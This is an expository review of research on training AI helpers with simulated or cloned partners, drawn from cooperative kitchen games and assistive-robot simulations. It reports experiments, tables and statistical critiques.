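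Training with a frozen partner would probably not have produced this exchange. If the partner has never learned to respond, the helper gets no reward for moving into its view, and reinforcement learning will train it to stop. The helper can still watch where the partner goes and infer what it wants, as in the soup example. But it can only use signals the partner already gives, and a partner that learned to work alone has had no reason to give any. Joint training allows the pair to invent better signals than either would have used otherwise.

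However, a person who takes the partner's place doesn't know the code. Woodward and colleagues hoped that people would understand it anyway, because the agents could communicate only by moving. They tested this with a game of collecting fruit on a five-by-five grid that held ten pieces. The players had ten timesteps, and only the person knew whether to collect lemons or plums. The pair gained a point for each correct piece and lost a point for each wrong one. Ten people who did not know the research each played 20 games with a helper and 20 without, in random order. Each person's helper came from a separate training run.

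People averaged 3.8 points alone and 4.2 with the helper, a statistically significant gain. Helpers paired with the partners they had trained with averaged 4.6, compared with 3.9 for an agent trained to work alone. People gained a little over half as much as the artificial partners did.

Woodward and colleagues traced the difference to games in which the helper misread the person's movements. In 12% of the games with people, the helper collected only the wrong fruit. In the rest, the pairs averaged 4.7 points, about the same as two artificial agents, so the helpers had no trouble working around a human player once they knew what to collect.

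This is the secret handshake problem again. In another version of the game, the agents within each training run always made their first move in the same direction, but that direction differed between runs. Woodward and colleagues suggest training each helper with a population of partners so that it relies less on such codes. Their experiment shows what joint training can add and how much of that remains when the helper works with people. They did not train a helper with a frozen partner for comparison, so the experiment does not show which method gives people the better helper.

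### Simulated patients who kept still

In robotics, the simulated person also needs a body. Assistive Gym, a simulator that Zackory Erickson and colleagues released in 2020, contains virtual patients and robots that learn to feed them, give them a drink, scratch an itch or wash an arm. *Assistive VR Gym* (Erickson, Gu and Kemp, 2020) then let real people take the patient's place, while the robot remained simulated. Participants wore a virtual-reality headset and held a controller in each hand, and the patient's virtual body copied their movements.

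They tested two robots. The PR2 stands beside the patient and uses one of its two arms, while the Jaco is a single arm that was fixed to the wheelchair in these simulations. Each robot had a separate policy for each task, eight in all, and each policy trained by reinforcement learning over 50,000 trials of 200 timesteps, or 20 seconds. Training one policy with a real person would have required them to sit or lie there for about 278 hours.

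The simulated patients were scripted. Before each trial, the program chose a random arm position for scratching and washing, or a random head position for feeding and drinking, and the patient held that pose until the trial ended. No part of the patient was learned, either beforehand or alongside the robot. Each patient had the body of an average man or an average woman.

When members of their laboratory tried the robots, Erickson and colleagues noticed that the robots often failed to move any closer to the person in the scratching and washing tasks. They concluded that the main causes were that real people differ in height and bend at the waist, while the simulated patients did neither. The researchers trained eight new policies in the same way, but with a random torso height in each trial (50 to 70 cm for men and 44 to 64 cm for women) and each of the three waist joints turned by up to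 10 degrees in either direction.

The revised policies did about as well as the originals with simulated patients, so the developers could not have learned from the simulator which set was better for people.

The formal study had eight participants, four women and four men, aged 19 to 24 and without disabilities. Each participant tried both versions of both robots on all four tasks, for a total of 16 trials of 20 seconds each. They sat in a real wheelchair or lay on a real bed and could move their head, arms and upper body. They knew what the task was but received no instructions on how to do it with the robot.

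Success meant getting at least 75% of the food or water into the person's mouth, making at least 25 scratching movements near the itch, or wiping at least 30% of the marks off the arm. Participants also rated four statements from 1 to 7, about whether the robot helped, they felt comfortable, they would feel safe with a real robot like it, and its speed was right. The table gives the success rates.

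| Task | PR2, original, simulated patients | PR2, original, people | PR2, revised, people | Jaco, original, simulated patients | Jaco, original, people | Jaco, revised, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding | 77% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 63% | 45% |
| Drinking | 59% | 75% | 75% | 32% | 0% | 42% |
| Scratching | 35% | 25% | 45% | 48% | 0% | 62% |
| Washing | 13% | 0% | 0% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
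| Average | 46% | 50% | 55% | 46% | 16% | 37% |

With people, the original Jaco policies never succeeded at any task except feeding. In one scratching trial, the arm moved behind the wheelchair instead of towards the itch. The PR2 did slightly better on average with people than in simulation, because its gains in feeding and drinking outweighed its losses in the other two tasks. It probably gained in those tasks because a person can lean towards a spoon or cup, which the motionless simulated patient can't do. A person who understands what the robot is trying to do can therefore be easier to help than a simulated patient.

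Varying height and waist posture more than doubled the Jaco's average and raised the PR2's by 5 points. But the Jaco became worse at feeding, and neither robot completed a single wash, though their rewards for washing improved a good deal. Small differences in the table mean little. With eight people and one trial each, the success rates should be multiples of 12.5%, and several aren't.

On average, participants disagreed that the original robots had helped them and agreed that the revised ones had. They also rated the revised robots as safer and more comfortable. All these differences were statistically significant. Participants always practised with a revised policy before starting a task, which may have slightly favoured the revised policies.

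Erickson and colleagues also found that torso heights in the original simulation differed significantly from the participants', while those in the revised simulation did not. The revised simulation still had a much wider spread of heights than the participants, whose torsos measured between 51 and 58 cm, but its range was useful because it included them. The new patients kept just as still as the old ones, so Erickson and colleagues had fixed much of the problem by changing the patients' bodies, without modelling how people move.

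He, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) did model movement, in *Learning Representations that Enable Generalization in Assistive Tasks*. Their patients could move one arm and the upper chest a little, and the robot had to find an itch whose position it didn't know. They first trained each patient together with a robot, so that the patient learned to help as far as it could. Varying a penalty on the patient's effort produced more and less active patients. They then used the finished patients to train a new robot, which also learned from examples of good actions by the earlier robots. Because the patients' training was already finished, the new robot could not develop a code with them.

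He et al. tested the new robot on simulated patients who itched on a part of the arm where no training patient had. The robot did best when it had also learned to predict the patient's next movement from what had happened so far. Such a robot can keep learning with a new patient because it can check its predictions against what the patient does, without a reward.

### Physical assistance in 2026

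Recent work has moved from virtual robots to real ones, and from reinforcement learning to imitation. *GenPHRI* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts from a written request, such as scratching a person's right forearm. Language models that can also interpret images design a room, pose a simulated person in it, place the robot and write code for its movements. The system runs this code on 100 simulated bodies to collect 1,000 demonstrations. A neural network then learns, without any reward, to reproduce the movements from what the robot's camera would see. The simulated people are again scripted and hold still.

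Twelve people then tried the trained robot, which had not practiced with real people. In one task it wiped their backs and the backs of their legs with a towel, and in the other it ran a scratching tool along their forearms three times. Wang and colleagues counted how many of the small targets on the skin or clothing the robot reached.

| Task | In simulation | With people |
|---|---|---|
| Wiping back and legs | 86% | 80% |
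| Scratching, arm still | 92% | 79% |
| Scratching, arm moved once | 92% | 63% |

The scratching robot scored 13 points lower with real people who kept their arm still than with simulated people, and another 16 points lower when the real people moved their arm. Part of the first drop may come from stricter scoring, since the tool had to touch the target on a real arm but only come within 2 cm of it in simulation. The second drop is harder to attribute to measurement differences, because both scores come from the same people and markers.

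This problem had not appeared in simulation. Wang and colleagues had also tested the robot with simulated arms that shifted by 2 to 3 cm, and the score stayed at 92%. Real participants, however, decided how far to move. The simulator can produce moving people, but the researchers had not trained the robot with them and suggest doing so next.

A robot can't help someone stand up if that person is motionless, because they have to push with their legs while the robot lifts. Ban, Nagai and colleagues (2026) therefore built a simulated partner that responds, in *Learning Robot Policies for Whole-Body Mobility Assistance via Dynamic Human Motion Generation*. Unusually, they used reinforcement learning for the simulated person and imitation for the robot.

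Ban and colleagues trained the simulated person first, while the robot followed a fixed script. They rewarded the simulated person for standing up with the robot's support and for moving in a way that a second network could not distinguish from recordings of real people. There were only twelve recordings for each task, from six participants. A random code, drawn once per episode, set the simulated person's timing and posture, so its habits stayed consistent within an episode but changed between episodes. They then froze the simulated person's policy.

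Next, a hand-written controller repeatedly helped the frozen person to stand. The controller could read the exact position of the person's armpits from the simulator, which a real robot can't do. The robot's policy then learned to imitate 957 successful attempts using only camera images and the positions of its own joints. It succeeded in 95.7% of new simulated cases, and in 74% on a harder task, lifting a person and carrying them elsewhere.

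The partner's strength made some difference. Robots trained with both full-strength partners and partners with a quarter of that strength did best. Those trained only with strong partners succeeded in 90.3% of cases, and those trained only with weak partners in 94%. The weaker partner seems to have been better to train with, perhaps because it left more of the work to the robot. To check that the robot's help was necessary, the researchers had it stop lifting partway, and the simulated person failed to stand in all 60 trials.

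A robot that learns by imitation is less likely to exploit its partner's flaws, because it copies a controller instead of searching for whatever earns the most reward. The partner still affects what the robot learns, though. Ban and colleagues discarded every attempt in which the simulated person failed to stand, including those where the robot had done something the person's policy couldn't handle. This left the robot with few examples of how to recover from a mistake, which they suspect caused some of its failures.

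The policy needed more training before it worked on the real robot. In a trial with a manikin, the robot's arms moved towards the right place but did not reliably rise high enough. Ban and colleagues then recorded five real demonstrations, 6 minutes and 26 seconds in total, in which one person operated the robot and another was helped, and continued the training on those. Afterwards the robot helped a different person to stand, at reduced speed and with an operator ready to stop it. The test shows that a few minutes of human data can be enough to get a policy trained in simulation working on a real robot. But the only participant was able-bodied, so it does not show how often the policy would succeed with the patients it is meant for.

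## A partner copied from human play, 2019

By 2019, the best-known results in reinforcement learning came from training agents against other agents, often earlier versions of themselves. These agents had played impressively against human experts at Go, StarCraft and Dota. It seemed plausible that the same method would produce good teammates, and mixed teams of people and AI agents had already done well at Dota and at a capture-the-flag version of Quake.

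Carroll and colleagues thought the agents on those mixed teams might have won through their own skill, without coordinating with anyone, so they designed the kitchen game to make coordination matter. They then compared self-play with training with a frozen partner cloned from recordings of people playing.

### Why a mistake helps a rival and hurts a teammate

Their argument starts with two small games. In each, the AI chooses left or right, and then the person does.

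In the competitive game, the person wants the AI's score to be as low as possible. If the AI goes right, it gets 3 points when the person replies well and 7 when the person makes a mistake. If it goes left, it gets less than 3 against a good reply, so it goes right. Because the AI has planned for the strongest possible opponent, a weaker one can only raise its score.

In the cooperative game, both players receive the same points. The AI plans for the best possible partner, so it goes left, where the person's best reply gives the pair 8 points. If the person makes a mistake, the pair gets 1 point, the worst result in the game.

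An AI that knew how often its partner made mistakes could allow for them. Suppose, for illustration, that going right always earned the pair 4 points, while going left earned them 8 if the partner responded correctly, with probability q, and 1 otherwise. Going left would then earn 8q + (1 − q) = 1 + 7q points on average, which is more than 4 only if q is above 3/7, or about 43%. Self-play prepares an agent for a q close to 1, because its partner in training has always been exactly as good as itself.

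Carroll and colleagues describe the same problem in a kitchen. The person stands near the dishes and a finished soup, while the AI faces a second pot that still needs an onion. The fastest plan is for the person to bring the onion and the AI to deliver the soup. But the person is probably about to pick up a dish. An AI that expects perfect play will go for a dish too, and nobody will bring the onion.

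### From recordings to a helper

The method had six steps, which the researchers repeated for each of the five layouts:

1. Pairs of people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, played together for about 1,200 timesteps. Carroll and colleagues discarded incomplete games and those that scored less than roughly what one cook could earn alone, such as 220 points in Cramped Room. This left 12 to 17 games per layout.
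2. They divided the games randomly into two groups and split each game into two recordings, one for each cook.
3. They described every recorded situation with 64 numbers chosen by hand. These include the player's distance and direction from the other cook, the nearest onion, the nearest dish and the nearest pot in each stage of cooking. With so few recordings, a network would have struggled to learn from a complete picture of the kitchen.
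4. A small neural network learned to predict the recorded player's next action from these numbers. They trained five networks on each group of games, then picked one from the first group as the training partner and one from the second as the human proxy. They deliberately chose a proxy that scored slightly higher, since a real person would probably play better than a clone.
5. They added the rule about random moves for a clone that gets stuck.
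6. They built the training clone into the game program and trained the helper with it by reinforcement learning. The helper, unlike the clone, received a complete picture of the kitchen.

Discarding the weakest games also removed some of the people a helper might most need to cope with, so the clones copy pairs who worked together reasonably well.

### Helpers that left the work to the clone

The last step failed at first. In most layouts, a helper that trained with a competent clone from the beginning never learned to play well and let the clone earn the points alone.

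Both partners receive the full team reward, so even an idle helper gets 20 points for every soup the clone serves. Suppose a clone working alone would earn 100 points per episode. A beginner that wanders at random gets in the way, and the pair earns 80. A skilled helper would bring the total to 160. The easiest improvement for the beginner is to stand still in a corner, which raises the score from 80 to 100. To reach 160, it would have to start moving again, and its clumsiness would lower the score at first. Reinforcement learning works by small improvements, so it can get stuck at 100. Researchers call such a policy a local optimum because no small change improves it.

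The survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a similar failure, the "lazy agent problem", in which one agent learns something useful and the other stops exploring because its experiments would disturb the first. The survey attributes the problem to agents seeing only part of their situation, but it evidently also occurs in a kitchen where both cooks can see everything.

Forced Coordination was the exception. Neither cook can make and serve a soup alone in that layout, so an idle helper earns no reward and has to learn.

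For the other four layouts, Carroll and colleagues began with self-play, where the helper's partner was a copy of itself. The copy was as unskilled as the helper at first, so the helper could not leave the work to it. Once the helper could cook, they gradually replaced the copy with the clone. In Cramped Room, the helper practised only with itself for the first 500,000 timesteps. The clone's share of the practice then rose steadily, reaching half at 1.75 million timesteps and all of it at 3 million.

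This improved the helpers but did not always fix the problem. In one of the two starting positions in Asymmetric Advantages, the trained helper still left most of the hard work to its partner. This can be difficult to see from the training score alone, because a pair with one good cook still scores fairly well.

### Results with the human proxy

Carroll and colleagues compared the clone-trained helper with three others. One was trained through self-play and another through population-based training, in which three agents practise with one another while the program repeatedly replaces the worst with an altered copy of the best. The third was the training clone itself, used as a helper.

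The self-play and population-based agents did extremely well with partners like themselves but far worse with the proxy, where they struggled even to match the clone, which had never trained for reward. The clone-trained helper did much better than these agents and came closer to the "gold standard" helper, which had trained with the proxy. The proxy's clumsiness was only part of the reason for the self-play agents' low scores, since the gold standard helper earned far more with the same partner.

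They repeated the comparison in two layouts with planning programs, which search for the best sequence of moves instead of learning a policy. One planner worked out the best plan for both cooks, made its first move, then planned again after seeing what its partner did. It did very well with a copy of itself but poorly with the proxy, largely because its plans relied on the partner moving without delay, and people are much slower than that. A planner with an exact model of the proxy scored much better.

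A third planner used the training clone to predict the proxy, and it often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game. The researchers had made all the players deterministic to keep the computation manageable, so nothing broke the loop. The two clones were made by the same method from the same group of human players, but they differed enough to ruin a plan that depended on exact predictions. The helper trained by reinforcement learning had practised with a clone that varied its moves, which probably made it less sensitive to such differences.

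### Sixty people take the partner's place

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people through Mechanical Turk. Each person played in all five layouts with one kind of helper, trained through self-play, through population-based training or with the clone.

The clone-trained helper scored higher than the other two in three layouts and about as high as the better of them in the remaining two. An analysis of variance, which compares differences between groups with variation within them, gave F(2,224) = 6.49. If the three helpers were equally good, a value that high would occur about twice in a thousand experiments. In follow-up tests, the clone-trained helper was significantly better than the self-play helper (p = .01) and the population-based one (p < .01). In some layouts, a person with the clone-trained helper scored significantly higher than two people together.

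The evidence for individual layouts is weaker. A reviewer for the NeurIPS conference (2019) pointed out that the error bars were clearly separate in only two layouts. Another noted that people seemed to have played the layouts in the same order, so practice could affect results on the later ones. The study with helpers also used a fixed order, which doesn't favour any helper but makes comparisons between layouts less reliable.

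The result also depends on which games one counts. Many participants did not try to cook. They watched the AI or stood in its way, perhaps to see what would make it fail, since they knew their partner was a program. Carroll and colleagues removed 41 games, including both these and the broken ones. Of the 41, 15 were with the clone-trained helper, 15 with the population-based one and 11 with the self-play one.

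With the uncooperative games included, F fell to 4.10 with 2 and 250 degrees of freedom. The paper reports p < .01, but the correct value is about .02. The clone-trained helper was still significantly better than the population-based one, but its advantage over the self-play helper fell just short of significance (p = .06). Removing the games seems fair for measuring how well a helper works with someone who wants to cook, and similar numbers were removed for all three helpers. But the researchers chose which games to remove after inspecting them, and real users also sometimes test a new machine.

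### Why the advantage was smaller with people

The clone-trained helper's lead over the self-play helper was smaller with people than with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues suggest this was mainly because people adapt. In Cramped Room, for example, the self-play helper always took the same route to deliver a soup, even when the person was standing in the way. People noticed this and moved. In Coordination Ring, it usually stuck to one direction and kept colliding with the person until they gave way. The proxy couldn't learn a helper's habits like this, so the self-play helper did worse with the proxy than with people.

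The clone-trained helper gained less from human adaptation because its habits were already easier to work with. In Coordination Ring, it kept to the shorter path when carrying a dish to the pot, but when carrying onions it usually went whichever way the person's route allowed. It also had no practice making use of a partner who learns, because the clone never learned.

The quality of the clone also mattered. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the clones played much worse than people, and Carroll and colleagues attribute the helper's weaker results there to its mistaken expectations. In layouts with a good clone and successful training, such as Cramped Room and Coordination Ring, the helper did better than a second person and both self-play methods.

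The clones also predicted people's actions in the games with helpers much better than the self-play and population-based agents did. This fits the explanation that a self-play helper fails because it acts as if its partner will behave as it does.

Carroll and colleagues improved the training settings after the study with people but updated only the simulated results. The two sets of scores therefore come from slightly different helpers, which may explain part of the difference between them.

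### What a clone does outside its recordings

A clone resembles a person only in situations like those in its recordings, and both its own mistakes and the helper's behaviour can lead it into unfamiliar ones. Reinforcement learning then trains the helper to exploit the clone's errors. Suppose nobody in the recordings ever left three onions in a row on a counter, and the clone happens to respond by carrying all three straight to the pot. A helper that lines up onions and waits will earn more points, so training reinforces the habit. But a person might not realise what the onions are for, or might need the counter space.

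An error in the clone can also teach the helper to avoid something useful. If the clone stops moving whenever a dish lies on a certain counter, the helper learns never to put one there, even though a person would pick it up. In both cases the training score rises, but the helper becomes less useful to people.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) proposes a remedy called DAgger, which collects the expert's choices in the situations the learner itself reaches and retrains the learner on them. It guarantees that the number of mistakes grows at most in proportion to the task's length. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves, however, that for the hardest tasks, being able to question an expert gives no better guarantee than ordinary cloning. For a frozen partner, DAgger would amount to recording people repeatedly,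 as Carroll and colleagues suggested.

Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, measured how clones and helpers behave in unusual situations. They borrowed the idea of a unit test from software engineering, where a programmer writes down a specific input and the output that a correct program should produce. Their tests place a player in a situation where the right response is obvious to a person. There were three kinds:

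- A state test changes the kitchen. For example, a finished soup is standing on a counter, and the player should pick it up and deliver it.
- An agent test changes the partner's behaviour. For example, the partner is holding a soup and wants to get past, so the player should move out of the way.
- A memory test also requires the player to notice something over time, for example that the partner has stopped moving and someone else must take over its work.

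They designed four new layouts, ran every test 50 times with varied starting positions and cloned new players from about 30 games per layout. For comparison, they wrote a planning program that lists the tasks, chooses one and walks towards it. It can pause, delay between tasks or take a poor route, with probabilities fitted to human games. The fitted probability of pausing averaged about 0.6 per timestep, which shows how slowly people play compared with a program.

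| Simulated person | State tests passed | Agent tests passed | Memory tests passed | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best clone | 21% | 45% | 29% | 71.8 |
| Planner fitted to human play | 81% | 74% | 53% | 77.7 |

The clone failed almost four out of five state tests, yet it earned nearly as many points as the planner in ordinary games. A helper that trains with such a clone will rarely see a sensible response to a misplaced soup or a cluttered counter. The average reward barely reflects these failures because such situations seldom come up in ordinary games.

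### Does the clone help only because it is noisy?

A clone moves less predictably than a self-play agent, so a helper that trains with it sees more varied situations. Carroll and colleagues considered whether this alone could explain their results. If so, any sufficiently erratic partner would work as well, and the human recordings would be unnecessary.

The researchers thought it unlikely that the self-play agents failed just because they met unfamiliar situations. Agents trained with population-based training, which is meant to make them more robust, failed in the same way. A planner that assumed an optimal partner also did poorly, even though a planner can work out what to do from any situation.

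The first reason is weak, because the population consisted of only three agents that had learned together. The second is stronger, because a planner's failure can't come from lack of practice and so must come from wrong expectations about its partner. But the planners played in only two layouts, and their main error was to expect a fast partner, which random pauses could correct without any recordings. Carroll and colleagues conceded that reinforcement learning over a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance. During the review, they also compared their method with a noisily optimal partner, which is a more direct test. The NeurIPS reviews mention this experiment but not its result.

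Later work supports part of the rival explanation. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten agents separately in self-play, then paired each with the others. They also trained ten more whose episodes began in varied situations. Ten times during training, they let the agents play in every possible pair and saved every tenth situation as a starting point. These agents still learned only with copies of themselves, so they could not develop shared conventions. The table gives the average score when an agent played with one from a different training run.

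| Layout | Ordinary self-play | Self-play from varied situations |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 257 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 59 | 140 |

Varied starting points more than doubled the score in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. Much of the apparent clash of conventions in these kitchens is therefore a lack of practice in unfamiliar situations. The test favoured the method, though, because the starting points came from games with the same agents later used as test partners.

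In *An Efficient End-to-End Training Approach for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023), Yan, Guo and colleagues added noise directly to the training partner, which was a copy of the helper mixed with a policy that acts completely at random. With a mixing weight of 0.3, for example, 30% of the partner's actions would be random. Without any human data, their helpers did as well as or better than helpers trained with populations of partners. But their helpers also learned to predict the partner's next action from its recent ones, so the results can't be attributed to the noise alone.

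The results in Cramped Room are hard to explain by noise and unfamiliar situations alone. Gessler and colleagues found that agents from separate self-play runs cooperate almost perfectly there, yet people in the 2019 study did better with a helper trained with a clone than with one trained by self-play. People must therefore differ from self-play agents in a way that those agents do not differ from one another. One obvious candidate is that people are slower, which a clone learns from the recordings. This comparison is only suggestive because the two studies trained their agents differently.

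The clone probably helped in both ways, by exposing the helper to more situations and by giving it better expectations of human behaviour. The 2019 experiment does not show how much each contributed, because it did not have people play with a helper trained with an equally erratic, non-human partner. The clone also did not supply all the variety the helper needed. Gessler and colleagues tried the 2019 helpers themselves and found that, if a person left plates on several counters, even the clone-trained one could end up standing in a corner or picking up and putting down the same onion.

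### Several clones instead of one

Knott and colleagues, including three of the researchers from the 2019 study, looked for ways to make helpers more reliable. They saw two weaknesses in training with a single clone, which behaves like a person only in familiar situations and represents only one kind of person.

To address the second weakness, they trained helpers with a pool of 20 clones and gave each helper a memory so it could work out during an episode which clone it was partnered with. Ideally, each clone would have copied a different person, but nobody had played enough games for that, so all 20 learned from the same recordings and differed only in the random numbers at the start of their training.

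Even this small amount of variety improved the helpers on all three kinds of test and raised their average reward with new partners. The single clone used for comparison was the best of the 20, so the improvement did not come from avoiding a bad clone.

Replacing the single planner with a pool of 20 usually made no difference or made the helpers worse, even though the planners in the pool differed from each other much more than the clones did. Knott and colleagues suspect the pool was too varied for the helper to learn to handle, and that a larger network or longer training might have helped. Helpers trained with ten clones and ten planners did about as well on the tests as those trained with 20 clones, and earned more reward. But the partners used to measure the reward were also half clones and half planners, and the whole reward advantage came from one of the four layouts.

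They also tried starting episodes in situations from the human games. This made the helpers more robust to surprises, but reward stayed about the same for those trained with clones and fell for those trained with planners. A developer who looked only at the reward would have rejected the change and missed the gain in robustness.

No helper passed more than 65% of the tests. The planning program, tuned for maximum skill, passed 86% of the state tests and 95% of the agent tests, so the tests were not unreasonably difficult. Knott and colleagues did not establish which helpers people would find most useful. They had tried games with people early on, but human players varied so much that only a very large study could have detected differences between the helpers.

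The 20 clones were also limited by the recordings they learned from. A pool of clones can average out quirks from one network's training, but it can't contain a style of play that none of the recorded people used. More varied pools made without human data later outperformed single clones.

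## Pools of frozen agents made without human data, 2021 to 2023

A program trained by self-play is often a poor teammate for people, but it can be a useful practice partner for a helper AI. If researchers stop its training early, it plays like a beginner. If they train another program from different random numbers, it may develop different habits. They can fill a partner pool with these programs without recording any human play.

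### Helpers for Space Invaders

In *Learning Robust Helpful Behaviors in Two-Player Cooperative Atari Environments*, Tylkin, Radanovic and Parkes (2021) trained helpers with partly trained partners in Space Invaders, an arcade game in which players shoot at rows of aliens. They made the game cooperative by having both players maximize the joint score and removing the bonus a player normally gets when the other loses a life.

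One network first learned to control both players. The researchers saved its policy for a single player at four points during training and froze these copies, which they called S1 (novice) to S4 (expert). They made two more S2 partners by changing the reward, so that one tended to stay close to its teammate and the other tended to keep its distance. Then they trained a separate helper as the best response to each partner except the expert. The table gives average scores over 100 games.

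| Partner | With a copy of itself | With the expert | With its own helper | With the helper trained for S2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 878 | 694 | 1,701 | 1,587 |
| S2 | 1,134 | 963 | 2,434 | 2,434 |
| S2, stays close | 1,111 | 457 | 1,932 | 1,227 |
| S2, keeps its distance | 1,141 | 711 | 2,375 | 1,548 |
| S3 | 2,141 | 1,826 | 3,844 | 3,792 |

Every partner did worse with the expert than with a copy of itself, while a helper trained for it raised the score by 74% to 115%. A difference in skill between the training partner and the actual one did little harm. With S1 and S3, the helper trained for S2 scored 93% and 99% as much as the helpers trained for those partners. A difference in style lowered the score much more. With the partners that stayed close or kept their distance, the same helper scored only about 65% as much as the helpers trained for them.

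Ten people then took the partner's place. They averaged 704 points with S2, 545 with the expert and 1,547 with the helper trained for S2. A helper that had practised for only as many episodes as S2 reached 1,083. The sample is small, but people scored more than twice as much with the best helper, which was trained without human data, as with S2 or the expert. That helper scored about the same with people as with the novice S1, so a weak artificial player may have been a reasonable substitute for them.

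### Fictitious Co-Play

Each Space Invaders helper had trained with a single partner. Strouse and colleagues put many partners into one pool and trained one helper for all of them, using the kitchen game. They called the method Fictitious Co-Play, after a technique for competitive games in which an agent practises against its own earlier versions. It works as follows:

1. Create 32 agents that differ only in their random seed. Train each in self-play for a billion timesteps, without ever letting it play with the others.
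2. Save a frozen copy of each agent every 10 million timesteps.
3. Keep three of these snapshots per agent: the untrained network, the finished agent, and the copy whose reward came closest to half of the finished agent's. This gives a pool of 96 partners.
4. Create a new agent, the helper. For each episode, draw a partner at random from the pool, let the two play, and update only the helper.

Agents trained from different seeds learn different conventions, such as walking clockwise or anticlockwise in Coordination Ring. Snapshots from different points in training add a range of skill, from a cook that moves at random to one that rarely wastes a step. The snapshots require no extra training, since every agent passes through these stages.

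Freezing the partners preserves this variety. If they kept learning alongside the helper, they could all settle on one convention. Because they stay fixed, the helper has to identify which kind of partner it has met and adapt. Its network has a memory, so it can use what the partner did earlier in the episode.

### What the snapshots add

Strouse and colleagues tested the method with three groups of partners that the helper had not trained with: a human proxy, a varied set of 60 self-play agents, and untrained networks. They also trained helpers with altered pools. One pool contained only the 32 finished agents, and others used four network designs instead of one, with or without memory and with wide or narrow layers. The table gives the average number of soups served in 540 timesteps.

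| Test partner | Full pool | Finished agents only | Finished agents, four designs | Full pool, four designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 | 9.9 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 | 11.1 |
| Untrained networks | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 8.4 |

Without the earlier snapshots, the helper served fewer than half as many soups with the human proxy and almost none with untrained partners. Varying the network design made up part of this drop, but did not help when the snapshots were included.

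The number of seeds mattered less than the inclusion of snapshots. With snapshots, a pool made from four agents gave 8.4 soups with the human proxy, compared with 4.7 for a pool of 32 finished agents. Sixteen agents with snapshots gave 10.2 soups and 32 gave 10.6. The gains then levelled off, with 10.8 for 128 agents.

A likely reason is that a fully trained agent does its share of the work and seldom stays in the way. A helper trained only with such partners gets no practice with a cook who blocks the dishes or leaves a pot half full. The full pool includes many cooks like that. A helper trained with the full pool also has an advantage in the test with untrained partners, because it has already trained with others of the same kind.

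The helper made most of the 8.6 soups itself when paired with an untrained partner, so much of its success with the human proxy could come from being able to cook alone. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) reports that cooks cloned from human play stay in one place most of the time, and suggests that the game ran too fast for the people they copied. A helper can score well with such a proxy by working around it, which is useful but not the same as cooperating.

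### Results with 114 people

In the final study, people played four games in each kitchen, each with a different type of AI partner, and after every second game they said which of the last two partners they preferred. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play helper served more soups than those with any of the alternatives. Their lead was large relative to the statistical uncertainty, at 7.8 standard errors over the clone-trained helper, 8.2 over agents that had learned together in a population of 32, and 12.3 over self-play. In every kitchen, the Fictitious Co-Play helper did about as well as the others or better. Leaving out the snapshots significantly lowered the score with people too. The clone-trained helper beat self-play, as in the 2019 experiment.

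The preference results were similar but weaker. People preferred the new helper to the self-play agent (p < .001). They also preferred it to the clone-trained helper, but that difference was barely statistically significant (p = .047), and in Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination people sometimes preferred another agent. People preferred the clone-trained helper to the agents from the population of 32, although they served about as many soups with both, so they evidently notice something about a teammate that the score doesn't measure.

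In recordings of the games, the Fictitious Co-Play helper moved in 35% of timesteps, more than the other agents in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, which suggests that it got stuck less often. Several participants complained about partners that stood still until the person moved aside. In kitchens with two pots, the helper used its main pot about 55% of the time, and people used theirs about 57%. The other agents relied heavily on one pot, so they helped less when a person was filling the other one.

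People moved rarely. Weaker partners also move rarely, but fully trained self-play agents hardly ever do this, which may be why the snapshots were so valuable. An untrained network is a poor model of a person's intentions, but training with one prepares the helper for a teammate who isn't where an expert would be.

### Is human data unnecessary?

Strouse and colleagues presented their method as a way to get better results without collecting human data. Whether the results were better depends on how good the rival helper was, and that helper had trained with a clone that learned from very little human data.

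Each kitchen had five recorded games of 1,200 timesteps between two people, compared with about 16 in 2019. Half of this data was used for the human proxy, so the training clone learned from the equivalent of two and a half games per kitchen, or about ten minutes of play, compared with about eight games for the 2019 clone.

Strouse and colleagues compare 12,000 timesteps of data per kitchen in the later study with 18,000 in the 2019 study, which understates the difference. Five games of 1,200 timesteps total 6,000, so the 12,000 apparently counts each cook's recording separately, while the 18,000 counts each game once. Measured the same way, the later study had a third as much data, not two thirds.

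This weakens the comparison, though perhaps not by much. The later clones did about as well as those of 2019, scoring well in the same three kitchens and poorly in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. They also didn't need the rule about random moves. But the unit tests of Knott and colleagues showed that a clone's own score is a weak measure of its quality as a partner. Fewer recordings also mean more situations in which the clone has nothing to copy.

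The number of partners is a bigger problem for the claim. The clone-trained helper practised with one partner and the Fictitious Co-Play helper with 96. The helpers therefore differed both in the variety of their partners and in whether those partners were made from human data, and the study can't separate the two effects. A fairer comparison would have used a helper trained with a pool of clones made from different people, or with the artificial pool plus some clones. Strouse and colleagues suggested combining the approaches but did not test this.

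The project used some human data. The helper never trained with a clone, but the researchers used the human proxy to help choose which agents to test with people. They also chose the pool size of 32 from a comparison that used the proxy. A team with no recordings would have had to choose the size another way.

A small reproduction, the bachelor's thesis *Fictional Co-Play for Human-Agent Collaboration* (Ordonez, 2022), found a different ranking. It used one consumer graphics card and about 25 million timesteps in total, compared with 33 billion for the original pool and helper. When paired with the 2019 human proxy in Cramped Room, the resulting helper did slightly better than the self-play helper but worse than the helper trained with a clone. The clone-trained helper had an advantage in this test because its training partner was so similar to the proxy. Still, the result suggests that artificial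 partners don't necessarily beat a clone when computing power is limited.

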